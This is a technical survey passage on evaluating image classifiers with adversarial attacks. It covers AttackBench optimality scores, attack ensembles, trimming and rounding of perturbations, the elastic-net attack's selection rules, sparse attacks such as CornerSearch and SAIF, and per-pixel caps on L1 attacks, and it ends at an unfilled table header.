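Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on a larger scale in *AttackBench*. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and some of them on four ImageNet models. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack succeeded. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its counts for CIFAR-10 (510) and ImageNet (140) add up to 650.

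Their main measure, optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any attack found for each image. It uses the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size:

optimality = (A × E − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (A × E − area under the best curve)

Here A is the model's accuracy before any attack, and E is the smallest size at which the pooled attacks fool the model on every image. Suppose a model classifies all three test images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations have sizes 1, 2 and 3. A is 1 and E is 3. The area under the best curve is the average of these sizes, 2. If an attack finds perturbations of sizes 2, 2 and 3, the area under its curve is 2.33, and its optimality is (3 − 2.33)/(3 − 2), or 67%.

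No attack reached 100%. The table shows the best and fifth-best attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Best attack | Optimality | Fifth-best attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | PDPGD | 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Elastic-net attack | 70% |
| L2 | Decoupled Direction and Norm | 92.9% | FMN | 90.8% |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD, targeted version | 97.6% | PDPGD | 90.8% |

PDPGD alternately updates the perturbation and the balance between the perturbation's size and misclassification. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The choice of attack matters most for L0, where the second-best attack, FMN, reached only 85.3%. PDPGD came first under L1 but fifth under L0, so an attack that does well under one sparse measure may not do well under another.

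Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART software library had about 26%. The ART version made five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller limits. On ImageNet, the original code reached 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while a version from another library, with a different default loss, reached 95.9% and 97%. An evaluator should therefore record the library, version and settings along with the attack's name.

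### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Since no attack is best for every image, Scionis and colleagues built an ensemble for each measure from their pool of seven solvers. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the passes that raise optimality most per pass. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows how each ensemble divides 12,000 passes per image and its average optimality on the test models. APGD-min is their minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD.

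| Measure | Share of passes | Optimality with 4,000 passes | Optimality with 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 71%, PDPGD 27%, FMN 3% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| L1 | APGD-min 75%, PDPGD 23%, FMN 3% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| L2 | PDGD 51%, ALMA 25%, APGD-min 24% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L-infinity | APGD-min 63%, PDPGD 29%, FMN 8% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

PDGD is a relative of PDPGD, and ALMA is another attack that adjusts the balance between size and misclassification as it runs.

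Most of the passes go to varied runs rather than longer ones. In the L0 ensemble, σ-zero's basic run gets 900 passes, while another 7,600 go to σ-zero runs that start from random points or aim at particular wrong labels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* supports this approach. With an earlier version of GRS, two 10,000-step runs from different starting points beat a single 23,000-step run in 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, with slightly less computation.

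Scionis and colleagues also compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for L1, L2 and L-infinity. With 12,000 passes, their ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. At the usual limit, their attack was slightly weaker than AutoAttack under L-infinity, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with AutoAttack under L1 and 1.5 points lower under L2.

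An optimality of 99% means that an ensemble comes close to the best result in its pool, not to the true minimum. All seven solvers use gradients, so they can all fail on the same model. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist sparse attacks, the L0 ensemble has an optimality of about 98%. But on models with the same kind of training, σ-zero failed to break 78% and 86% of images at a 20-pixel limit, while Sparse-RS failed to break 35% and 61%. Counting pixels puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, but sparse-PGD counts pixels as Sparse-RS does and still failed to break 75% or more. A pool for sparse examples should therefore include at least one attack that does not depend entirely on the gradient.

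### Building a pool for a weighted score

None of these attacks minimises the weighted score of L0 and L-infinity. σ-zero and the pixel attacks mainly produce examples with few changes but a large maximum change, like candidate A. L-infinity attacks produce examples with small changes to almost every value, like C. An evaluator who runs only these two kinds of attack may miss a compromise like B.

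One way to fill the gap is to run a pixel attack at several limits, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 pixels, and to add L1, L2 and elastic-net attacks. The elastic-net attack combines L1 with the square of L2.

Saving every successful example during an attack also helps. *AttackBench* notes that many implementations return the last example they reach, which may not be the smallest. FMN keeps the smallest success, but only under the measure it is minimising. An L1 run might therefore discard an example with a slightly larger L1 but a much lower L-infinity. If the evaluator records the L0 and L-infinity of each success, it can use the score to choose among all of them.

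### Restoring changed values

Attacks often change more values than necessary. The evaluator can remove the excess changes by restoring original values as long as the predicted label stays wrong.

The simplest method undoes the changes one at a time, starting with the least influential, and puts a change back only if the example is no longer adversarial without it. Each test takes one run of the model. After a full pass, the evaluator can test the remaining changes again, because a change that was necessary earlier may no longer be necessary.

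For 1,000 changes, binary search takes about ten tests instead of 1,000. The evaluator sorts the changes from least to most influential and restores the first half to their original values. If the label stays wrong, the evaluator tries restoring more changes, and otherwise tries fewer. This method can leave some needless changes in place, because it only restores changes from the start of the list and assumes that restoring more of them never helps the attack.

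*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) measured the benefit of using binary search to remove needless changes in attacks on spiking networks, which process information as on-off pulses. This step cut the mean number of changes from 568 to 521 and the median from 389.5 to 351.5, reductions of about 8% and 10%. The attack had already chosen its pixels carefully, so a less selective attack might benefit more. Each pixel in the input recordings was 0 or 1, so every change had a size of 1 and the experiment provides no evidence about the peak.

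The gradient sometimes predicts poorly which changes matter least. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared each changed pixel's predicted contribution with the actual effect of restoring it. The rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 on four robust ImageNet models, but 0.25 or less on seven of the 12 CIFAR-10 models, and negative on two of those seven. Running the model with each change undone takes longer but measures the effect directly.

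### Shrinking, rounding and testing again

Once the unnecessary changes are gone, the evaluator can shrink the rest. The usual method is to multiply every remaining change by the same factor and search for the smallest factor that keeps the label wrong. Ten rounds of binary search find this factor to within about 0.001. When Pintor and colleagues start FMN from an image of another class, they first use a similar ten-step search to bring that image closer to the original.

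The next step is to round each value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. Rounding barely affects the peak, but it lowers L0 if some changes are small enough to disappear. It can also undo the attack, because shrinking has left the example right at the model's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by adjusting one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

Suppose an attack changes five values of a 100-value input. A linear model multiplies each change by a fixed number, adds the results, and returns the wrong label if the total is at least 2.1.

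| Changed value | Change | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The total is 2.75, which leaves the attack a margin of 0.65. The next table shows the example at each step of the clean-up, with the score at w = 0.5.

| Step | L0 | Peak | Total | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
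| Original attack | 5 | 0.500 | 2.750 | wrong | 0.275 |
| Restore values 5, 4 and 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 2.300 | wrong | 0.260 |
| Multiply the rest by 0.913 | 2 | 0.457 | 2.100 | wrong | 0.238 |
| Round to 116/255 and 93/255 | 2 | 0.455 | 2.094 | correct | – |
| Raise value 2 to 94/255 | 2 | 0.455 | 2.102 | wrong | 0.237 |

Restoring values lowers L0, but it lowers the peak only if it removes the largest change. Shrinking the changes lowers the peak without affecting L0. Here, rounding brought back the correct label, and raising value 2 by one brightness level made the example adversarial again. Raising value 2 instead of value 1 kept the peak at 0.455. Capping the largest change could lower the peak a little more, to about 0.433 before rounding, because value 2 would keep its full change of 0.40.

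The order of the steps affects the result because each restored value leaves less room to shrink the remaining changes. The table below shows what happens if the evaluator stops restoring values earlier and then shrinks the changes that are left, before rounding.

| Values restored | L0 | Peak after shrinking | Score at w = 0.5 | Weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.382 | 0.216 | below 0.41 |
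| 5 | 4 | 0.389 | 0.214 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 0.404 | 0.217 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 2 | 0.457 | 0.238 | above 0.84 |

At w = 0.5, restoring only value 5 is best. Restoring as many values as possible gives the worst (highest) score of the four options, despite having the lowest L0. A change is needless at every weight only if undoing it leaves the attack with at least as much margin. Any other change helps keep the peak low, and the weight determines whether that is worth an extra changed value. The evaluator should therefore shrink the example after each restoration and add every version to the pool.

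Every version needs a final test on the saved file. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reran the model on every reported success and checked that the label was still wrong, at most k pixels had changed, and all values were between 0 and 1. For a weighted score, the evaluator should also recalculate L0 and the peak from the saved file, since rounding may have changed both. If a cleaned-up version fails the test and a small adjustment does not fix it, the version before clean-up stays in the pool, provided it passes the same test.

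## The elastic-net attack and its rules for picking the final example

EAD, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, searches for adversarial examples using a weighted sum of two distance measures, and can use the same sum to pick its final example. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) also tested a rule that instead picks the successful example with the lowest L1 distance. Since both rules choose from the same kind of search, comparing them shows how much the result depends on the selection rule.

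### The objective

For a targeted attack, EAD solves this problem:

minimise c × f(x + δ) + β × L1 + L2² subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The term f measures how far the model is from returning the target label, t. A classifier gives every label a raw score and returns the label with the highest one. EAD compares the score of t with that of its strongest rival:

f = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ)

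If t scores 4 and the highest-scoring other class scores 7, f is 3. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of 0 when the two scores are equal, so making the error more confident does not lower f further. A higher κ, which Chen and colleagues call the confidence, makes the attack continue until t leads by κ. The perturbation is then larger, but the example is more likely to fool other models too.

The constant c weights misclassification relative to distance, and β weights the L1 distance relative to the squared L2 distance. When β = 0, the objective is the same as in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

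The last two terms, β × L1 + L2², form the elastic-net score. Each changed value adds β|δᵢ| + δᵢ² to it, so the L1 part is larger only when the change is smaller than β. At β = 0.001, this is about a quarter of one brightness step.

For values between 0 and 1, neither L1 nor L2² can exceed n, so dividing both by n converts the elastic-net score to the form used earlier. Setting β = 0.001 has the same effect as putting a weight of about 0.001 on L1/n and 0.999 on L2²/n.

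### One shrink-or-reset step

Gradient descent handles f and L2² well, but L1 has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. EAD therefore deals with L1 separately. It first takes a gradient step on c × f + L2², and then compares each input value with the original:

- If the difference is more than β, EAD moves the value back towards the original by β.
- If the difference is β or less, EAD resets the value to the original.
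- If the result is below 0 or above 1, EAD moves it to the nearest limit.

The table shows one such step for five input values with β = 0.01.

| Original | After the gradient step | Difference | After shrinking or resetting | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.290 |
| 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.015 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 0.408 | 0.008 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.560 | −0.040 | 0.570 | −0.030 |
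| 0.98 | 1.050 | 0.070 | 1.000 | 0.020 |

The step returns the third value to its original level, which lowers L0 from 5 to 4. It shrinks large and small changes by the same amount, which barely affects a change of 0.30 but removes two-thirds of a change of 0.015. Over many steps, the only changes that remain are those the gradient keeps rebuilding.

EAD also adds momentum, starting each gradient step a little further along the direction of the last move. Because it tests the shrunken version for success rather than the version with momentum, the final example keeps the resets.

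### Two decision rules

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c, starting from 0.001, which gives up to 9,000 versions of each image. Every version that the model classifies as the target label is a candidate. The elastic-net rule picks the candidate with the lowest β × L1 + L2², and the L1 rule picks the one with the lowest L1.

The four candidates for the 100-value input show how far apart the rules can be.

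| Candidate | L1 | L2² | Elastic-net score at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 change of 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.811 |
| B: 10 changes of 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.903 |
| C: 100 changes of 0.04 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.164 |
| D: 40 changes of 0.25 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 2.510 |

The L1 rule selects A, which changes one value, while the elastic-net rule selects C, which changes all 100. The elastic-net rule would select A only if β were above 0.21, and the highest β that Chen and colleagues tried was 0.05.

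### How β changes the examples

The next table gives averages for 1,000 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen target label and a final example picked by the elastic-net rule. The attack succeeded on every image. For the last column, Chen and colleagues minimised the same objective with Carlini and Wagner's method, which rewrites each pixel as a function that stays between 0 and 1 and then uses ordinary gradient descent.

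| β | L1 | L2 | Peak | L1 with Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 22.46 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 23.11 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 22.42 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 22.27 |
| 0.05 | 13.38 | 2.712 | 0.919 | – |

Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut L1 by 40% and raised the peak by 66%. Raising it to 0.05 barely reduced L1 further and raised the peak again. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, too high a β increased even L1, whose mean rose from a low of 5.15 at β = 0.005 to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to excessive shrinking and resetting.

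The last column shows that adding a term to the objective does not guarantee that the search will reduce it. With Carlini and Wagner's method, L1 on MNIST stayed between 22.3 and 23.1 for every value of β. On CIFAR-10, the same method reduced L1 by 15% between β = 0 and 0.01, while EAD reduced it by 39%.

### The same search with a different rule

In that table, β affects both the search and the selection. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues kept β at 0.001 and changed only the selection rule. All the attacks in the next table succeeded on every image.

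| Dataset | Rule | L1 | L2 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| MNIST | L1 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Elastic-net | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet | L1 | 40.90 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

The L1 rule lowered mean L1 by 19% on MNIST, 26% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet, but raised the peak by 29%, 75% and 23%, respectively. These differences are large for a step that requires no extra computation, since it only changes which successful example the attack returns.

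Some of each difference could be due to chance, because the target labels were random. Chen and colleagues report two averages for the L1 rule on CIFAR-10 at this β, 6.07 and 6.13, so the variation there appears small compared with the gap of about 2 between the rules.

On MNIST, switching to the L1 rule at β = 0.001 had about the same effect as keeping the elastic-net rule and raising β to 0.005. On CIFAR-10, the L1 rule with β = 0.0001 gave averages of 7.70 for L1, 0.472 for L2 and 0.089 for the peak, all lower than with the elastic-net rule and β = 0.001. An evaluator who wants a low L1 may therefore do better to search with a small β and use the L1 rule than to search with a large β.

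The choice of rule mattered much less for transfer, which means using examples made on one model to fool another. Chen and colleagues made MNIST examples on an ordinary network and tried them on one with defensive distillation. At κ = 50, 98.6% of the examples chosen by the elastic-net rule fooled the distilled network, as did 98.1% of those chosen by the L1 rule. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 87.4% at its best setting.

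### How little L1 counts in the elastic-net rule

This table shows why the two rules disagree so much. It splits the elastic-net score at β = 0.001 into its two parts, using the averages for examples that the elastic-net rule selected.

| Dataset | β × L1 | L2² | Share of the score from L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.017 | 4.004 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.252 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.069 | 2.443 | 2.8% |

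The figures are approximate because they use the square of the mean L2 instead of the mean of the squared L2, which is at least as large. The true shares are therefore no higher than these. At β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is close to a plain L2 rule.

On ImageNet, the average example from the L1 rule had an L1 28.6 lower than the average from the elastic-net rule, and an L2² only 0.11 higher. It still has the worse elastic-net score, because the lower L1 reduces that score by only 0.029. The two averages would tie at a β of about 0.004. The same calculation gives 0.06 for CIFAR-10 and 0.27 for MNIST. The MNIST figure is about 70 times the ImageNet one, so a β that suits one dataset may be far too low for another.

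### The search gives L1 more weight than the rule does

Although L1 adds little to the score, setting β = 0.001 cut mean L1 on MNIST by 23% compared with β = 0. This is probably due to the size of the shrinkage.

EAD shrinks each change by β, whereas the standard method for this kind of problem shrinks it by β times the step size. The proof in the paper's supplement omits the step size when deriving the shrinkage for β × L1, then combines the result with a gradient step that includes it. Because the step size starts at 0.01 and falls, the shrinkage is at least 100 times as strong as it should be for the stated objective. In effect, a search at β = 0.001 minimises c × f + 0.1 × L1 + L2² at first, and gives L1 still more weight later.

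With a step size of 0.01, the L2² term shrinks a change of δ in a single value by 0.01 × 2δ, or 0.006 for a change of 0.30.

| Shrinkage at β = 0.001 | Pull from L1 | Changes on which L1 pulls harder than L2² |
|---|---|---|
| By β, as in EAD | 0.001 | below 0.05 (13 brightness steps) |
| By step size × β | 0.00001 | below 0.0005 (an eighth of a step) |

Torchattacks, an open-source library with its own version of EAD, has the same mismatch. Its code shrinks the perturbation by β without multiplying β by the step size, then selects the final example by L2² + β × L1. It also reduces the step size during each round. Three-quarters of the way through a round, the step size has halved and L1 has 200 times as much weight in the search as in the selection rule.

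The published results fit this explanation. If the search minimised the elastic-net score at β = 0.001, its examples should have lower scores than those from other searches. The next table shows this score for three searches, calculated from their averages.

| Dataset | EAD at β = 0.001 | EAD at β = 0 | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.260 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
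| ImageNet | 2.51 | – | 0.73 |

EAD did worse with the L1 term than without it on its own score, where lower is better. The gap on MNIST is small enough to be chance, but on CIFAR-10 the score was more than 50% higher, and on ImageNet it was over three times that of Carlini and Wagner's examples. EAD at β = 0 matches Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a weak optimiser does not explain the gap.

A correctly scaled step might have had little effect. At β = 0.001, it would initially shrink each change by 0.00001, as the published algorithm does at β = 0.00001. With the published algorithm at that lower β, mean L1 on MNIST was 22.60, compared with 22.63 at β = 0. The mismatch may therefore be why EAD is a useful source of sparse candidates at the β values Chen and colleagues chose.

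For an evaluator, it is best to set β separately for the search, where it controls which candidates EAD generates, and for the decision rule, where it controls which candidate EAD selects. For the selection to reflect the same balance as EAD's early steps, β in the rule would have to be about 100 times as high, or 0.1 instead of 0.001. That is high enough to favor the L1 rule's average example on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on MNIST.

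### What L1 leaves unknown about sparsity

Chen and colleagues use L1 as a stand-in for L0 and do not report L0 itself. The averages do set a floor. For a perturbation that changes L0 values, L1 cannot exceed √L0 × L2, so:

L0 ≥ (L1/L2)²

The two sides are equal when all the changes are the same size, as for candidate B, where (3.00)²/0.90 = 10. The table applies the formula to each attack's mean L1 and L2, counting each colour separately.

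| Dataset | Input values | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 130 | 76 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,207 | 266 | 98 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 108,000 | 1,980 | 655 |

To produce a typical example, Carlini and Wagner's attack must have changed a large part of an ImageNet photograph, while EAD could have changed less than 1% of it. But a lower minimum doesn't prove that fewer values changed. An example with a minimum of 655 changed values might have thousands of slightly changed ones, and only a direct count would show how many.

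EAD also doesn't directly control the peak, the largest change to any pixel, because its objective has no L-infinity term. Its squared L2 term penalises a large change only in proportion to the square of that change. For the hardest target labels on MNIST, the L1 rule at β = 0.01 gave a mean peak of 1.00, meaning that at least one pixel changed fully from black to white or from white to black. Under a weighted score of L0 and L-infinity at w = 0.5, any such example scores more than 0.5, however few pixels it changes.

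The experiments are also old. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers were small networks from Carlini and Wagner's study, and the ImageNet classifier was Inception v3, which Chen and colleagues tested on 100 images. Attacks succeeded easily on all of these models, so the tests provide little evidence about how selection works on a model where attacks rarely succeed and leave few candidates to choose from.

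### The test against the Madry model

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, offers a harder test. The Madry Lab trained an MNIST classifier this way on perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and challenged others to fool it within that limit. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017). They made examples on three undefended networks of the same design and tried them on the Madry model.

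The table gives their results for 1,000 images with random target labels. PGD limits only the largest change to any pixel, and its results are for the limit that worked best.

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 50, β = 0.01 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 0.60 |

EAD had the highest success rate and the lowest L1 and L2 distortion. When Sharma and Chen made the examples on one undefended network instead of three, EAD's best success rate was 82.7%.

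These results show that training the Madry model against small peaks gave it little protection against sparser changes with large peaks, which supports the case for measuring more than L-infinity. They do not show that the model failed at its task, because the examples' mean peak of 1.00 is more than three times the limit in the lab's threat model.

Sharma and Chen go further and argue that EAD's examples have minimal visual distortion. They support this with sample images, not a study of viewers. The images come from an untargeted attack with κ = 10, which fooled the Madry model only 39.9% of the time, with a mean L1 of 19.2. Raising κ to 50 increased the success rate to 99.6% but tripled the mean L1 to 57.7.

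The effect of β also depended on the confidence. In the targeted attack, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 had these effects:

| κ | Success at β = 0.0001 | Success at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 27.4% |
| 30 | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The L1 penalty helped most when the attacker kept the perturbation small. At κ = 50, the examples were already strong enough to transfer, and β made no real difference to the success rate.

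Extending the defence to larger peaks did not work. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model on peaks of 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, little better than guessing. Training on EAD's examples was more practical but gave only modest protection. When Chen and colleagues did this with their own MNIST network, the mean L1 size of EAD's perturbations rose from 14.11 to 17.04 under the L1 rule, but the attack still succeeded every time.

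### Ranking in AttackBench

Newer attacks find smaller L1 perturbations than EAD. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues ranked EAD fifth under L1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Its optimality on ImageNet was 90.7%, compared with 98% for the best attack, a version of Auto-PGD. EAD needed less than a quarter of the time taken by any of the four higher-ranked attacks, and used about 600 of the 2,000 passes it was allowed.

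EAD's results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between models. On an adversarially trained model from 2023, it reached 86%, compared with 97% for the best attack. On another, trained to generalise to unfamiliar attacks, it reached only 48%, compared with 94% for the best. Evaluating the second model with EAD alone would make it look considerably more robust than it is.

AttackBench tests EAD's search more than its decision rule, because it records the successful perturbation with the smallest L1 norm found during a run, even if the attack returns a different one. Its ranking therefore doesn't penalize an attack for finding a good example and then discarding it under the elastic-net rule, although in ordinary use the user would receive an example with a larger L1 norm.

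### Choosing a version of EAD

The figures above are for the Foolbox library's version of EAD, which uses the elastic-net rule. The version in ART did far worse on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 53.3% and a success rate of 85.2%. It used up its allowance early because it made about five backward passes for every forward pass.

IBM's original program, *EAD Attack*, and the AdverTorch library can run with either rule for picking the final example. The elastic-net attack in Torchattacks runs 100 steps per value of c by default, compared with 1,000 in the original experiments.

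IBM's instructions also suggest saving time by fixing c at a high value and searching only once. That suits a test of whether an attack can succeed, but it is a poor way to find a minimal example because a high c gives distance less relative weight and a single search produces fewer candidates.

An evaluator who uses EAD to generate candidates for a different score can bypass its built-in selection rules by saving every successful example. The report should give the β used in the search, κ, the number of rounds and steps, and the selection rule, including the rule's own β if it has one.

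## Caps, priorities and Pareto search in place of a weight

With a weighted score, a large enough improvement on one measure can make up for any loss on the other. An evaluator who does not want to allow that, or who cannot defend a particular weight, can cap one measure, rank the goals in strict order, or search for a range of trade-offs and choose among them afterwards. Each method replaces the weight with another decision, which may be easier to justify.

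### A cap for the whole image or for each pixel

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein look for the fewest pixels they can alter to change the model's answer, with a cap on how much each colour value can change. Their program, CornerSearch, first tests each pixel on its own, moving its red, green and blue values up or down by the full cap in all eight combinations. It ranks these changes by how far they push the model towards an error. If no single pixel is enough, it tries random combinations drawn mostly from the top of the ranking, first of two pixels, then of three or more, until one succeeds or it reaches a set maximum number of pixels.

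A single cap for the whole image ignores what the image shows. It has to be very small to hide changes in a plain area such as the sky, where people notice almost any variation. Croce and Hein therefore also tried a separate cap for each pixel. For each colour, they take the standard deviation of the pixel and its two neighbours in the same row, do the same for the column, and use the square root of the smaller result, σ. The new colour value is:

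yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ

Here i is the pixel, j is the colour and κ sets the overall strength. All three colours share one λ, so the pixel's brightness changes more than its hue.

For greyscale images, the formula is x + λσ instead. Suppose a grey pixel of 0.50 has neighbours of 0.40 and 0.60 in its row and 0.30 and 0.70 in its column. The row has the smaller standard deviation, about 0.08, and σ is its square root, about 0.29. With κ = 0.5, the pixel can change by up to 0.14. If both neighbours in the column were also 0.50, σ would be zero and the pixel could not change. This keeps the attack away from horizontal and vertical edges, where a changed pixel stands out.

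In Croce and Hein's example photograph, the attack without a cap changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes were easy to see. With one cap for the whole image, it changed 2.7% of the pixels, still visibly. With a cap for each pixel, it also changed 2.7%, but Croce and Hein could not see the difference. Hiding the changes took nearly 70 times as many pixels. The attack also failed more often with per-pixel caps, succeeding only 50% to 70% of the time on standard models.

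Croce and Hein's gradient-based version must bring each proposed perturbation within both the caps and a limit of k pixels. It trims every change to its cap, then keeps the changes at the k pixels with the largest gain. The gain is the squared size of the proposed change minus the squared amount trimmed off. When caps differ between pixels, the largest proposed change may be dropped. For example, a proposed change of 0.50 with a cap of 0.05 has a gain of 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475, while a change of 0.30 with a cap of 0.30 has a gain of 0.09.

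### SAIF: limiting a mask and a magnitude

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, limit both measures and maximise the model's loss. They split the perturbation into a mask, s, which controls where the image changes, and a pattern, p, which controls by how much:

maximise loss(x + s × p, y) subject to s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ k, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 and |pᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The product is elementwise. Limiting the sum of the mask again uses L1 as a substitute for L0, but Imtiaz and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes no more than k input values.

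SAIF uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the best extreme points that the limits allow for the mask and the pattern. The mask's point has a 1 for up to k of the most useful values and a 0 for the rest, and the pattern's point has ε or −ε for every value. The attack then moves part of the way towards these points. Any point between two allowed points is also allowed, so the attack never needs to bring a perturbation back within the limits.

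The table shows how often SAIF made Inception-v3 return any wrong label for an ImageNet photograph. A dash means the paper gives no result for that pair of limits.

| Peak limit | 50 values | 100 values | 200 values | 1,000 values | 3,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255/255 | 90% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 100/255 | 60% | 90% | 100% | – | – |
| 10/255 | – | – | 10% | 89% | 100% |

Reaching a success rate of about 90% required changing 50 values with no effective cap on the largest change, 100 values with a cap of 100 steps, and 1,000 values with a cap of 10 steps. Going from 50 to 100 values lowered the cap by 3.1 steps per added value, but going from 100 to 1,000 lowered it by only 0.1. If each example reached both limits, the weighted score would select the 1,000-value version at any weight below about 0.99, because 1,000 is under 0.4% of the 268,203 input values in these images.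 An evaluator who considers 1,000 changes too many would find it easier to cap the number of changes than to set a weight of 0.995.

Both limits matter, because when Imtiaz and colleagues removed the limit on the mask, the attack changed every pixel, even with a peak limit of 10. With both limits in place, SAIF usually did much better than older sparse attacks. With limits of 1,000 values and 10 steps, for example, it succeeded on 89% of images, compared with 41% for GreedyFool, which picks pixels greedily. The exception was at 10 values and 100 steps, where SAIF never succeeded and GreedyFool succeeded on 2.4%. Imtiaz and colleagues call SAIF's changes imperceptible based on sample images, but they did not test this with viewers.

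### How tight a cap L1 attacks can bear

An L1 limit restricts the total change but not how an attack distributes it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a study from October 2026 by Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, tests whether L1 attacks need their large changes to succeed. The authors kept the L1 limit, B, and added a cap, c, on each input value:

|δ₁| + … + |δ_d| ≤ B, with |δᵢ| ≤ c and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

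The tests covered the L1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN, along with SLIDE, which at each step moves only the values with the largest gradients. After each step, the capped attack replaces the perturbation with the nearest one that meets the L1 limit, the cap and the valid range. It applies a soft threshold, which works like EAD's shrink-or-reset step with λ in place of β, and then trims the changes to the cap and the valid range. If trimming alone meets the L1 limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, the attack finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

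The table shows the result for a proposed perturbation of (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05), with B = 0.60 and c = 0.25.

| Limits applied | λ | Result | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 limit only | 0.10 | (0.40, 0.20, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| L1 limit and cap together | 0.025 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.075, 0.025) | 0.60 |
| L1 limit first, cap afterwards | 0.10 | (0.25, 0.20, 0, 0) | 0.45 |

Applying the limits together lets the attack change other values more to make up for what the cap removes from the largest one, whereas that part of the perturbation is lost if the cap is applied afterwards.

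The main experiment covered two standard models on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With three attacks per model, this gave 18 settings. B was 4 for the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet, and the caps were 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 brightness steps. For each setting, Shirian and colleagues found the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

In all 18 settings, that cap was 32/255 or lower. The median setting kept 97% of the attack's success, while its peak fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, (L1/L2)², nearly tripled. The same ratio gives the minimum L0 for EAD's examples. The table shows five of the settings.

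| Dataset and model | Attack | Cap (steps) | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in median peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
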